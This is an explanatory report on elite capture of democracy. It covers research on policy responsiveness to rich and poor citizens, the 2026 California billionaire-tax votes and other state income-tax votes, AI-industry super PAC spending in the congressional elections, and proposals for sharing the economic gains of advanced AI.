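Enns's 2026 criticism is more serious. It concerns another of Gilens's tests, which used only proposals for which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 points. In that test, policy seemed to follow the rich and ignore the poor. Enns attributes this result to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each of two sets of data disappears when researchers combine them. Four invented bills show how this works.

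| Bill | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent support bills A and B more than the poor do, and whichever of the two has more support among the poor is more likely to pass. The same is true of C and D, which the poor support more than the affluent do. But if we combine all four, bills with 30%, 50% and 70% support among the poor all have the same average chance of passing, 30%, so the poor seem to have no influence.

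When Enns accounted for the two kinds of bill in Gilens's data, the estimated response to the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while the response to the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31. This doesn't prove that politicians listen to the poor. The four invented bills would look the same if politicians ignored the poor and each bill's chance of passing were half its support among the affluent plus 5 percentage points. In Enns's simulations, his corrected method also detected influence for the poor when they had none. He therefore concludes that Gilens's data can't show which income group policy follows.

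Proposals that the affluent support more than others do are still more likely to pass. In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires …"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns doubts that this pattern always benefits the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them supported a cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, compared with 6% of the poor. Under this pattern, the cut was more likely to pass, although most of the affluent opposed it. This is a good reason not to call the pattern influence, but it doesn't explain why proposals that appeal more to the poor are less likely to pass.

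The data give clearer results about organised business, because interest groups' positions differ a lot from the public's. When Enns treated the public as one group, policy responded to both the public (with a coefficient of 3.11) and business groups (2.37), and the difference was not statistically significant. Business groups are therefore associated with policy about as strongly as all citizens together, which is hard to reconcile with equal influence. Some of this association may arise because lobbyists back proposals that already look likely to pass.

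Polls also miss proposals that never get far enough for pollsters to ask about them. If wealthy donors persuade both parties to avoid mentioning a tax, the data will contain no question about it.

### Studies of European countries

In similar studies, Lea Elsässer, Armin Schäfer and colleagues in Germany, Wouter Schakel in the Netherlands and Mikael Persson in Sweden also found that policy follows the wishes of richer citizens more closely. If that gap is real, American campaign spending can't be its only cause, since private donations play a much smaller part in these countries' elections. Politicians' backgrounds, or higher turnout among richer people, might help explain it. However, some of this research, including Schakel's, uses the method that Enns criticises, so the results may agree across countries partly because of a shared error.

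Other studies find smaller gaps or none. Enns cites a study that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes of residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods on the same proposals, and found no sign that poorer people were less well represented. He also cites works, including a 2024 review by Mads Elkjær and Michael Klitgaard, showing that results depend on the place, the party in power and the policy, and that policy sometimes best fits the wishes of middle-income or even poor people.

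Researchers also disagree because their methods differ. They can count majorities or measure degrees of support, and can study every proposal or only the disputed ones. Depending on these choices, the same American data can suggest near equality of influence or complete domination by the affluent.

### What the middle class keeps after tax

Another approach is to look at who ends up with the money rather than at opinion polls. *The Democratic State and Redistribution*, by Elkjær and Iversen, compares incomes before and after taxes and transfers in 17 advanced democracies from 1980 to 2019 to see whether governments made up for growing market inequality. If the rich had captured fiscal policy, or if governments were too afraid of losing mobile capital to tax it, the middle class should have fallen behind both before and after taxes and transfers.

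Inequality before taxes and transfers rose markedly everywhere, but redistribution was critical in compensating the middle class and, to a degree that surprised Elkjær and Iversen, the poor. The middle class therefore kept its position much better after taxes and transfers than before them. The United States was a large exception.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that the rich have captured redistribution in every rich democracy, but weaker evidence about who holds power now, because a tax system can compensate people without any new decision. In the opening five-person example, suppose only the richest person's income rises, from 40 to 65. The median voter's income before tax falls from 30% of the average to 20%. If the tax rate stays at 70%, her income after tax falls only from 72% of the average to 68%, because the richest person pays more tax and everyone shares the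 revenue. Existing programmes may have protected Europe's middle classes in the same way, and those programmes partly reflect the political power of earlier generations. Still, an elite in full control could have cut the tax rate, and in most of these countries the middle class kept its protection.

### Why American votes did not slow inequality

The United States is the country where the capture explanation looks most plausible, but it has competitors. In *Why Hasn't Democracy Slowed Rising Inequality?*, Bonica, McCarty and colleagues (2013) considered five:

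- Republicans and many Democrats came to accept a freer form of capitalism, with lower top tax rates, less regulation and less support for transfers.
- Immigration and low turnout among the poor made voters richer, on average, than the population as a whole.
- As incomes and wealth rose, more people felt able to do without social insurance from the government.
- The rich influenced elections, laws and regulation through campaign contributions, lobbying and jobs for former politicians and officials.
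- Some institutions made politicians less accountable to the majority, and polarisation made it harder to pass anything at all.

Only the fourth is clearly elite capture. The second is a failure of broad participation, with the same effect as discarding poor people's ballots in Brazil. Under the third, voters want less redistribution. Gridlock can help the rich without any effort from them, as when Congress leaves the minimum wage unchanged and inflation reduces its value. The first could have several causes, including donors' influence, economists' advice and changes in voters' own views.

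The effects of political spending are hard to measure, even when the totals are known. The financial sector alone spent about $2 billion on lobbying and federal campaigns in 2015–16, according to figures cited in *Why Inequality Does Not Undermine Democracy* (Ansell and Samuels 2018). Firms would hardly spend so much if they expected nothing in return, but some of the money comes from rival interests whose efforts cancel each other out. Spending totals from the 2026 campaigns don't measure influence on policy either.

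The beliefs about fairness described earlier could produce much of the same result without any spending. Majorities of the rich, the middle and the poor agreed on 80% of the proposals in Gilens's data, and Gilens concluded that self-interest has only a weak effect on what most people want from government. Equal influence might therefore change less than critics of money in politics expect. But money can also influence these beliefs, because the rich can pay for newspapers and think tanks that defend inequality as fair.

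Many political disputes are not about class. In his Monkey Cage post, Gilens predicted that policy equally responsive to all Americans would bring more progressive taxes, higher unemployment benefits and stronger regulation of business, but also more prayer in public life and less access to abortion. When the government allowed the abortion pill, it sided with most affluent Americans against most middle-income Americans. That decision did not make the affluent richer, so counting every such win will overstate elite capture of economic gains.

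These cultural disputes have also changed who votes for which party. *Polarization of the Rich* describes how the Democrats began to win more of the affluent vote in the 1990s and had a majority of it by the 2010s. It attributes this partly to educated voters' liberal views on culture, and partly to how each party's economic policies did and did not change. A party that depends on affluent suburbs has reason to be cautious about taxing them, so affluent people's votes can protect high incomes even if no one has bought the party's policies.

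### Whether concentrated wealth weakens democracy

Growing wealth may also give the rich both the means and a reason to weaken elections. The five-person example shows the reason. If the richest person earns 10, the median voter chooses a tax rate of only 25%, which costs the richest person about 1.6. If the richest person earns 40, the loss is 23.45. Quadrupling the richest person's income therefore multiplies their potential loss from a fair vote by about 14.

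In *Income Inequality and the Erosion of Democracy in the Twenty-First Century*, Eli Rau and Susan Stokes (2025) compared countries and found that democracy was more likely to erode where incomes were more unequal. *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, a blog review of this research, accepts that the association is fairly robust, even when Rau and Stokes account for polarisation, the age of the democracy and state capacity. Its main objection is that the association doesn't show that inequality causes the erosion, since unequal countries may also have other problems that could explain it, such as weak courts or a history of ethnic conflict.

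Comparing American states removes some of these differences because the states share a constitution and a federal government. *Rising Wealth Inequality and Democratic Backsliding across U.S. States*, a working paper by Manuel Schechtl, combines new estimates of wealth inequality in all 50 states with an index of how democratic each state is. Democracy scores tended to fall in states where wealth inequality rose. The link was strongest for the wealth shares of the richest, from the top 1% to the top 0.01%. Growing Republican representation in a state's legislature was associated with lower democracy scores where wealth inequality was rising.

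Schechtl used a panel comparison, like the studies of new democracies. This matters because the most unequal states are not always the least democratic. In an interview with the Stone Center (2025), which studies inequality, he cited New York, where wealth is very unequal but democracy scores are fairly good. Other changes could still explain the link. National party strategy, for instance, might have led some legislatures to redraw districts and restrict voting in the same years that rising house and share prices made their states' richest residents richer.

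Several broader studies find no effect. Ansell and Samuels compared three measures of democracy with inequality in income, land and wealth in over 100 countries since 1960, and found no link in any combination. They point out that the United States was more equal in the mid-twentieth century, when many Black citizens could not vote, and that Turkey became less democratic with no apparent change in inequality. The blog review's own comparisons of countries over time gave mixed results, and any effects were very small.

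The positive and null results do not directly contradict each other. Rau and Stokes studied this century, when elected leaders have often weakened democracy from within, while Ansell and Samuels's data also cover decades when coups were the more common threat. Schechtl's results suggest that very large fortunes may also matter more than ordinary income gaps, although the blog review found no significant link between democracy and the top 1%'s share of wealth. The evidence so far makes concentrated wealth a plausible cause of democratic decline, but not an established one.

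Ansell and Samuels explain their null result by arguing, like Albertus and Menaldo, that economic elites often help to design democratic institutions. They add that democracies protect property better than dictatorships do, so the rich have little reason to attack elections. If they are right, elections may survive high inequality partly because elites have already limited what voters can do with them.

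In his interview, Schechtl suggested taxing large fortunes or limiting how their owners can use them in politics. He pointed to Massachusetts, where a state tax on incomes above $1 million raised nearly $3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, more than the state had expected. He said that millionaires were not moving away, though opponents of taxes on the rich often warn that they will.

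## The American votes of 2026 on billionaires' wealth and AI

In November 2026, California voters rejected a one-time tax on billionaires' fortunes and narrowly approved a ban on similar taxes in future. Billionaires gave about ten times as much to defeat the tax as its supporters raised to pass it. The result looks like elite capture, but on the same day voters in California, Washington and Colorado chose higher taxes on top incomes, in Colorado against better-funded opponents. Two networks with money from the AI industry also spent at least $117 million on that year's congressional campaigns.

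### The billionaire tax and the ban

Under Proposition 40, anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026, would have owed up to 5% of their net worth, payable at once or over five years. According to the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, the rate would have risen from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion, and real estate and certain pensions would not have counted. A person with $1.05 billion would have paid 2.5%, or about $26 million. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, would have paid about $10 billion of his roughly $200 billion.

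A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, sponsored the tax to replace federal money that Congress had cut from public health insurance for poorer Californians. The tax would have put 90% of its revenue into healthcare and the rest into education and food assistance.

The union wanted to tax wealth because income taxes miss much of what billionaires gain. California taxes gains on shares only when the owner sells them. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, sold no shares in its parent company and took no pay or dividends from it, so they probably owed no income tax on their Google fortunes in those years.

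Proposition 42 amends the state constitution to ban new state taxes on owning shares, businesses, intellectual property and other personal property, including retirement accounts but not real estate. It also bans most retroactive taxes. A group funded by Brin and other technology investors put it on the ballot as a "poison pill", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026). If the billionaire tax had also passed, but with fewer "yes" votes than Proposition 42, the courts could have struck it down. Voters rejected Proposition 41, which would mainly have required audits of programmes paid for by new special taxes but could have had the same effect on the billionaire tax.

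California voters rejected Proposition 40, the billionaire tax, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Jefferson Public Radio, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). They passed Proposition 42, the countermeasure, by 51.3% to 48.7% (CBS News, *California Proposition 42 passes*). These figures are not final, because the secretary of state has until December 11 to certify them (CalMatters, *Live California election results*, 2026). In the November 9 count, Proposition 42 had about 5.61 million "yes" votes and Proposition 40 had 5.16 million. To be safe from the countermeasure, the tax would have needed about 51.3% of the vote on it instead of a bare majority.

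Turnout was 58% of registered voters, according to KSBY's *San Luis Obispo County ranks second in California for voter turnout* (2026). Many adults are not registered, so the share of all adults who voted was lower, possibly too low to count as broad participation. In San Luis Obispo County, turnout was 88% among people aged 65 to 74 and 50% among those aged 18 to 24. Higher turnout among older people may have helped Proposition 42, whose supporters promised to protect retirement savings.

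### How much each side spent

California's 2026 ballot campaigns were the most expensive in the state's history, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). Published totals for the money against the billionaire tax differ because they cover different donors and dates. The lowest total comes from an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, a Florida television station.

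| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $333 million | Money raised by one committee, Building a Better California, which opposed Proposition 40 and backed the countermeasures | WFTV |
| $378.4 million | Donations from all very wealthy opponents, including money for the countermeasures | Jefferson Public Radio |
| over $500 million | All spending against Proposition 40 and for the countermeasures, in filings to November 17 | Los Angeles Times |
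| $33.5 million | Money raised by the campaign for Proposition 40 | Jefferson Public Radio |

All of the opposition totals cover more than Proposition 40. The largest may also count some money twice, since Building a Better California passed along donations from other billionaires. The Los Angeles Times' earlier *Why California’s billionaire tax failed to get the support many had anticipated* (2026) put the supporters' total at roughly $100 million, perhaps because it combined all three measures, but most reports describe a ratio of about ten to one between the two sides.

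Billionaires had reason to spend this much even if they doubted it would work. By one of the lowest estimates, the tax would have cost them $30 billion, so spending $378 million was worthwhile if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by 1.3 percentage points. In the captured-democracy model, this spending is the price of influence, and it was about 1% of the potential loss. The amount spent therefore shows how much was at stake, but not whether it changed the result.

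The opponents also had little trouble organising. Brin alone gave more than $130 million, so they didn't need to persuade thousands of people to contribute. The millions of Californians who might have gained from better-funded healthcare relied mostly on one union, which spent about $32 million.

### Whether the advertising decided the vote

The vote was a case of elite capture only if billionaires' influence changed the outcome, and the result was close enough that it might have. The tax would have passed if about one voter in 35 had switched from "no" to "yes", and the ban would have failed if about one in 75 had switched from "yes" to "no".

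The economist Gabriel Zucman, a leading supporter of wealth taxes, believes campaign money was critical to the defeat of California's billionaire tax. In KJZZ's *Why did California's billionaire tax fail to surf the blue wave?* (2026), he argues that voters saw almost nothing but arguments against the tax on television and in their mail. A ballot measure also has no party label to guide voters who know little about it. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, these are the voters campaign money can win over.

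Some evidence suggests that the advertisements changed minds. Support for Proposition 40 in a University of California, Berkeley poll fell from 48% in August to 42% in October, a larger fall than the margin of defeat. Support also fell for Proposition 3, a separate measure to keep an existing tax on high incomes, even though the measure had no well-funded opposition. Tia Orr, who leads the state council of the service workers' union, blamed that fall on advertisements against the billionaire tax. Labour groups had not planned to spend much on Proposition 3, but spent about $88 million.

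However, leading Democrats also opposed the tax. Governor Gavin Newsom campaigned against it, as did Xavier Becerra, whom voters elected to succeed him. So did Planned Parenthood, which runs health clinics, and the California Teachers Association, which objected that schools would get too little of the money. The state Democratic Party and the main labour federation supported the tax, so loyal Democrats received conflicting advice. *California rebukes billionaire tax, voter ID measures*, by Riquelmy, quotes the political scientist James Adams, who thinks this split, rather than the advertising, defeated Proposition 40.

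The two explanations overlap. Dan Schnur, who teaches politics at several California universities, observed that the advertisements showed teachers, nurses and firefighters instead of billionaires. The advertisements would have persuaded fewer people without these allies and reached fewer people without the money, so it may not be possible to say how much of the defeat each caused.

The argument that elites captured the vote is stronger for Proposition 42. The people it protects paid to put it on the ballot, and their campaign emphasised ordinary people's savings. Adams thinks supporters carefully disguised that it would nullify the billionaire tax, and said that even he had been unsure how to vote. But some voters may have only wanted a guarantee that the state would never tax their retirement accounts. The same donors also backed Proposition 41, which failed, so their spending did not always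 succeed.

Joshua Rauh, a Stanford economist who opposed the tax, compared support for it with support for Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate. The gap between the two was largest in the progressive counties around San Francisco Bay, where people are most likely to know a billionaire or work for one. He argues that advertising can't easily explain this pattern, although opponents may have advertised more there. People in these counties may understand the technology business better, or they may fear for their jobs and shares. If they feared for their jobs, the result would still reflect billionaires' informal power, but not their campaign spending.

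Without a natural experiment, researchers can't separate the advertising's effect on a single statewide vote from the effects of the Democratic split or doubts about the tax itself. Rick Hasen, a specialist in campaign finance law, also warned against generalizing about ballot spending from a measure aimed at the state's richest people.

### Departures and the revenue dispute

Billionaires can also influence a tax vote by moving. Brin and Page began leaving California before January 1, and Newsom warned that others would follow. But Zuckerberg agreed with Meta to stay for eight years in return for shares he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, supported the tax, according to CBS News.

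How much the departures mattered depends on the revenue estimates, which differ widely. The union expected the tax to raise $100 billion, or 5% of the roughly $2 trillion that California's billionaires own. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions". A paper from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research centre at Stanford, estimated that the tax would raise about $30 billion, but that the state would have a net loss of $38.9 billion after losing future income tax from departing billionaires, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The Hoover Institution's voter guide, *PROP 40*, estimates $40 billion in revenue and a net loss of $25 billion.

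According to the guide, at least six billionaires with a combined $536 billion left before the cutoff date. But 5% of the remaining wealth would still come to about $73 billion, so the lower estimates must also depend on other assumptions, such as further departures or assets the tax would not have covered.

The predicted long-run loss depends even more on assumptions. One of Proposition 40's drafters co-wrote a paper estimating that California's billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax. Losing 30% of that would cost the state about $1 billion a year, which would take 30 years to cancel out a one-time gain of $30 billion. Hoover reaches a net loss by assuming that the lost income tax is permanent and grows over time. Some of this loss may happen even without the tax, since people who left before the vote may not come back.

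A voter who accepted Hoover's figures could reject the tax just to protect the state budget. Other economists thought the tax was worthwhile, including Daron Acemoglu, who helped develop the captured-democracy model. But even a voter who reached her own conclusion was partly responding to what billionaires might do, as in the earlier example of capital flight.

Proposition 40 was meant to weaken this threat by taxing people according to where they lived ten months before the vote. Proposition 42 now bans that approach except in a state-declared emergency. The ban works much like the constitutional limits that outgoing dictatorships leave behind, but California voters approved it themselves and can repeal it with another ballot measure. Supporters of a wealth tax say they may try again in 2028.

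### Higher taxes on top incomes

Voters rejected Proposition 40, but three states voted on taxes on high incomes the same day, and the side that wanted higher taxes won each time. The defeat therefore did not show a general dislike of taxing the rich.

| Measure | What it does or would have done | Result | Side with more money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Proposition 3 | Keeps an extra tax of 1–3% on incomes above about $360,000 | Passed, 59% to 41% in an early count | Supporters of the tax |
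| Washington Initiative 645 | Would have repealed a 9.9% tax on income above $1 million | Failed, 58% to 42% | Supporters of the tax |
| Colorado Amendment 87 | Replaces a flat 4.4% income tax with rates of up to 8.4% on income above $1 million | Passed, 51.4% to 48.6% | Opponents of the tax |

In Washington, the Democratic governor and the major unions supported the tax. The state attorney general's office also put a warning on the ballot that repeal would mean cuts to education and healthcare. A pollster quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California nixed a billionaire tax* (2026) found that this warning made people significantly more likely to support the tax. The office may therefore have influenced the result without buying any advertising. Opponents are still challenging the tax in court.

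Colorado gives the best evidence that a majority can beat better-funded opponents. The main committee for Amendment 87 raised about $2.7 million, according to HPPR's *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87, imposing higher income taxes on top earners* (2026). Four opposing committees had about $8 million between them and spent some of it on a countermeasure that failed. The outgoing Democratic governor and his elected successor also opposed the amendment, so a split among leading Democrats isn't always enough to defeat a tax on the rich.

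But the Colorado campaign was much smaller than the fight over Proposition 40 and less one-sided, with a spending gap of about three to one. Amendment 87 also offered most voters a definite benefit, since about 97% of taxpayers will get a small tax cut, worth $175 to $325 a year, according to CBS News' *Colorado voters approve Amendment 87 which changes how income taxes are calculated*. Even so, Woodruff's *Supporters of Colorado’s graduated income tax measure celebrate victory* notes that Coloradans had rejected similar taxes in 2013 and 2018.

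These victories show that rich people can't block every tax they dislike. They are weaker evidence about the very richest, who can hold most of their wealth in unsold shares. The paper by Proposition 40's co-author estimates that California billionaires pay about 0.2% of their wealth in state income tax each year. At that rate, they would take 25 years to pay as much as the one-time 5% tax. Voters can therefore raise income taxes on executives and surgeons while barely taxing the largest fortunes.

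### Two AI networks in the congressional elections

Companies and investors in AI also spent heavily on congressional elections, mostly to influence how the government regulates the technology. They worked through super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks wanted opposite policies. The table combines figures from NDTV Profit, which carried a Bloomberg report on the results, and Scripps News, which examined donation records before the election.

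| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Major donors | Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, which gave half |
| Money raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Money spent | at least $54 million | over $63 million |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

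The best-known contest between them was the June primary in which Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state law to regulate AI, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, Public First reportedly spent $15 million to support him, and he lost. He would have had the advantage if money alone had decided the race, so his defeat doesn't prove the industry's power, as some accounts claim it does. The attacks might still have caused his defeat, since advertisements against a candidate could matter more than those in his favour, but one primary is too little evidence to tell.

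Afterwards, Leading the Future faced a backlash. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Bores said that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The captured-democracy model leaves out this kind of backlash.

The networks opposed each other, so their spending may have partly cancelled out. But both depended on a few rich donors, so the contest resembled the struggles between landowners and industrialists in nineteenth-century Britain. Voters may have benefited from hearing both sides, although neither network had to represent voters' interests.

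### Why win rates say little

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races, compared with 59% for Public First's. Leading the Future supported many candidates who were already almost certain to win, so its higher win rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. For example, a network that backed 40 candidates with a 95% chance of winning and eight with a 50% chance would expect 42 winners out of 48, one more than Leading the Future's 41, even if its spending changed no votes.

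By late October, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept. The industry did poorly in competitive races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, lost despite more than $4 million in support from Leading the Future's network. Republican House candidates in North Carolina and Montana also lost after receiving over $500,000 each, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

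These defeats are weak evidence that the money failed, because Democrats did well nationwide and might have won these seats anyway. Donors also tend to give to candidates who are in trouble, as they did in South Carolina, where the network joined the race in the final weeks. Heavy spending can therefore be associated with losing even if it wins some votes.

Across all interest groups, the success rate of outside spending depends on how it is counted. Of the $3.2 billion that outside groups spent on general elections for Congress, 44% supported winners, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*. Yet the side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. The percentages differ because a few groups spent enormous sums on losing candidates in a small number of races. For example, Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly every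 statewide race, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler. Neither percentage measures how many votes the spending changed.

Giving money to safe candidates can still make sense for a donor who wants access to them in office. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. A network could therefore get the policy it wants without changing any election result. It could also discourage other politicians from writing laws like Bores's by showing them what might happen at their next primary.

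Candidates don't always take their donors' side, however. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors opposed. Like the research on money and policy described earlier, these campaign figures leave out any bills that donors stop before anyone introduces them.

### Voters' views of AI

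In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The second figure is harder to interpret because it combines two issues and doesn't show which candidates these voters preferred as a result. Someone worried about a nearby data centre's electricity use may have no opinion on AI safety rules.

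Still, numbers like these give politicians a reason to resist the industry's money. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Joe Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters on this issue more than they fear donors. Their votes on AI laws will test his prediction better than the election did. Neither exit-poll question was about who should receive the profits from AI, the subject of recent bills for public ownership.

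## Who would own the gains from advanced AI, and plans for a public share

Most people live on their pay, so how advanced AI affects ordinary incomes depends first on how much of national income still goes to workers. If that share fell far, most of the gains from AI would go to whoever owns the machines and the companies that run them. Economists, politicians and AI companies have proposed several ways to give the public part of that ownership or of the income from it.

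### Machines that complement workers and machines that replace them

More machines can raise or lower the labour share, depending on how easily businesses can use them in place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If hiring people becomes 1% more expensive relative to using machines, businesses use about σ% more machines per worker. Machines and workers are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

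The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") shows why this matters. If capital and labour have equal weights, and *k* is the amount of capital per worker, then

output per worker = (½*k*^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

If competition sets pay equal to what one more worker would add to output, then

labour share = 1/(1 + *k*^ρ)

When *k* is 1, the labour share is 50% whatever the value of σ. The table shows what happens when *k* rises to 100.

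| | Labour share | Pay per worker | Capital income per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Complements (σ = 0.5) | 99% | 1.96 | 0.02 |
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 9% | 2.75 | 27.50 |
| Perfect substitutes | 1% | 0.50 | 50.00 |

When machines complement labour, a hundredfold increase in machines reduces their owners' total earnings from them, because the extra machines are worth little without workers to use them. When the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour (σ) is 2, the labour share collapses but pay still rises more than fivefold. Workers gain nothing only when machines are perfect substitutes for them.

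Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times. This measure leaves out most income from self-employment.

There is no settled estimate of how much AI has reduced the labour share. The American labour share was falling in the 2000s, long before companies used AI widely. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes AI's economic effects as disappointing so far outside narrow uses such as coding, but cites a study linking AI development to lower labour shares in European regions.

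### Full automation and the concentration of wealth

In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a close substitute for American labour. When the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose, which limited the growth of inequality. Trammell and Patel expect this limit to disappear once AI and robots can do all the work.

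Incomes would then depend on what people own, and ownership is very unequal. The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. Forty-two percent of Americans own no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes, which would be of little use to an automated economy.

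The gap would then widen, because the rich would still save more and earn more on their savings. Suppose one family has ten times as much capital as another, and its capital grows by 8% a year while the other's grows by 4%. After 50 years, the richer family has 66 times as much. Today the poorer family can work, and its children may earn good salaries. After full automation, it would have no comparable way to catch up. Poor countries would face the same problem, since they have grown mainly by putting their plentiful labour to better use.

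Large investors can also buy into promising companies before the public can. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. Private investors had valued Anthropic, for example, at $965 billion by June 2026, AP reported. When the company sold shares to the public in November, the price implied a value of about $1.5 trillion.

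Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme, and that it would have to be global. Investors can already shift capital abroad by funding new projects there, and faster growth would speed this up. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. With returns of 5% a year, it takes around a decade for the investor to have twice as much there as in the other country. With returns of 100%, it happens within a year. Robot factories also would not need to stay near skilled workers.

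### Obsolescence, and who pays a tax on capital

The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal, but doubts that the share would reach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he points out that the labour share approaches zero only if people have no advantage in any task, or if capital keeps growing relative to labour forever. Capital stops growing when the return on another machine no longer covers the value the machine loses each year plus the 3–5% he estimates savers want as a reward for waiting. Competition from newer models makes AI hardware lose value quickly, perhaps by 30% a year.

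The CES example with σ = 2 shows how much this matters. At 100 units of capital per worker, one more unit adds 27.5% of its cost to yearly output. This return falls as capital accumulates, but never below 25%. If savers want 4%, the results are:

| Value machines lose each year | Return investors need | Capital per worker in the long run | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | grows without limit | approaches 0 |
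| 23.5% | 27.5% | 100 | 9% |
| 30% | 34% | about 8 | 26% |

In this example, a modest change in how fast machines go out of date therefore determines whether workers receive a quarter of income or almost nothing. But the example holds technology fixed. Rapid progress would also make each new machine more productive, so it could raise or lower the labour share.

Albrecht's second objection is that workers would end up paying the tax on capital. Savers who want 4% after tax will build fewer machines until the return is high enough to cover the tax as well. In the case shown in the middle row of the table, if governments everywhere took half of savers' returns, savers would need 8% before tax, so capital would fall from 100 to about 15 per worker and pay would fall from 2.75 to 1.21. The tax would raise 0.59 per worker. Even if workers received all of it, they would end up with 1.80, a third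 less than without the tax. A global agreement would not prevent this, because savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of moving it.

This result depends on savers refusing to accept less than 4%. If the rich kept saving anyway, perhaps because they already had more than they could spend, capital would stay at 100. The tax would then raise 2 per worker, and workers would have 4.75 in total. Trammell and Patel's forecast assumes that the rich are patient savers, and that patience would make the tax work better. Albrecht's argument also weakens as wages approach zero, since owners can't pass a tax on to workers who earn nothing. It is strongest during the transition, when people still live mostly on their pay.

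### Comparing ways to share the income

Growiec and colleagues compare the main proposals in a model where machines need instructions from either people or AI. Once AI can give all the instructions, software becomes plentiful but chips and robots remain scarce, so most income goes to their owners. The share going to AI software may rise sharply at first, but it then falls towards zero.

| Policy, with any revenue paid out equally | Does it spread ownership? | Income inequality after full automation |
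|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | yes | lower |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | no | lower |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | no | lower |
| Tax on energy or land | no | somewhat lower |
| Tax on consumption | no | somewhat lower |
| Tax on the use of AI software | no | unchanged |

Universal basic capital gives everyone a share of the income from capital, and they can't sell or add to that share. It grows automatically with the economy, whereas legislators have to vote to raise a cash payment. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for the cash payment to grow more slowly than their own income. Shared ownership therefore offers some protection against elite capture, provided that those same owners of capital can't change its rules instead.

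A tax on AI software could reduce inequality in the short run, while the software still earns a large share of income. A tax on land can't drive capital abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that all natural resources account for no more than about 5% of world income, so taxing them wouldn't be enough by itself to limit inequality. Consumption taxes discourage saving less than capital taxes do, which answers part of Albrecht's objection.

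The comparison deliberately leaves out the details of how people save and how markets work, so it ranks policies by who would receive the income, not by how much income there would be. Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel about how much there would be.

### The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the largest plan for public ownership, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on June 18, 2026. The bill would require any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI to give the government half of its shares. It covers makers of AI chips, data centres and advanced robots as well as AI models. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

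Companies would pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more to a public fund, halving every existing owner's stake. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at then-current valuations.

The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, minus running costs. That is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Paying everyone that amount would leave nothing for the healthcare, education and housing the bill also mentions, unless the fund grew.

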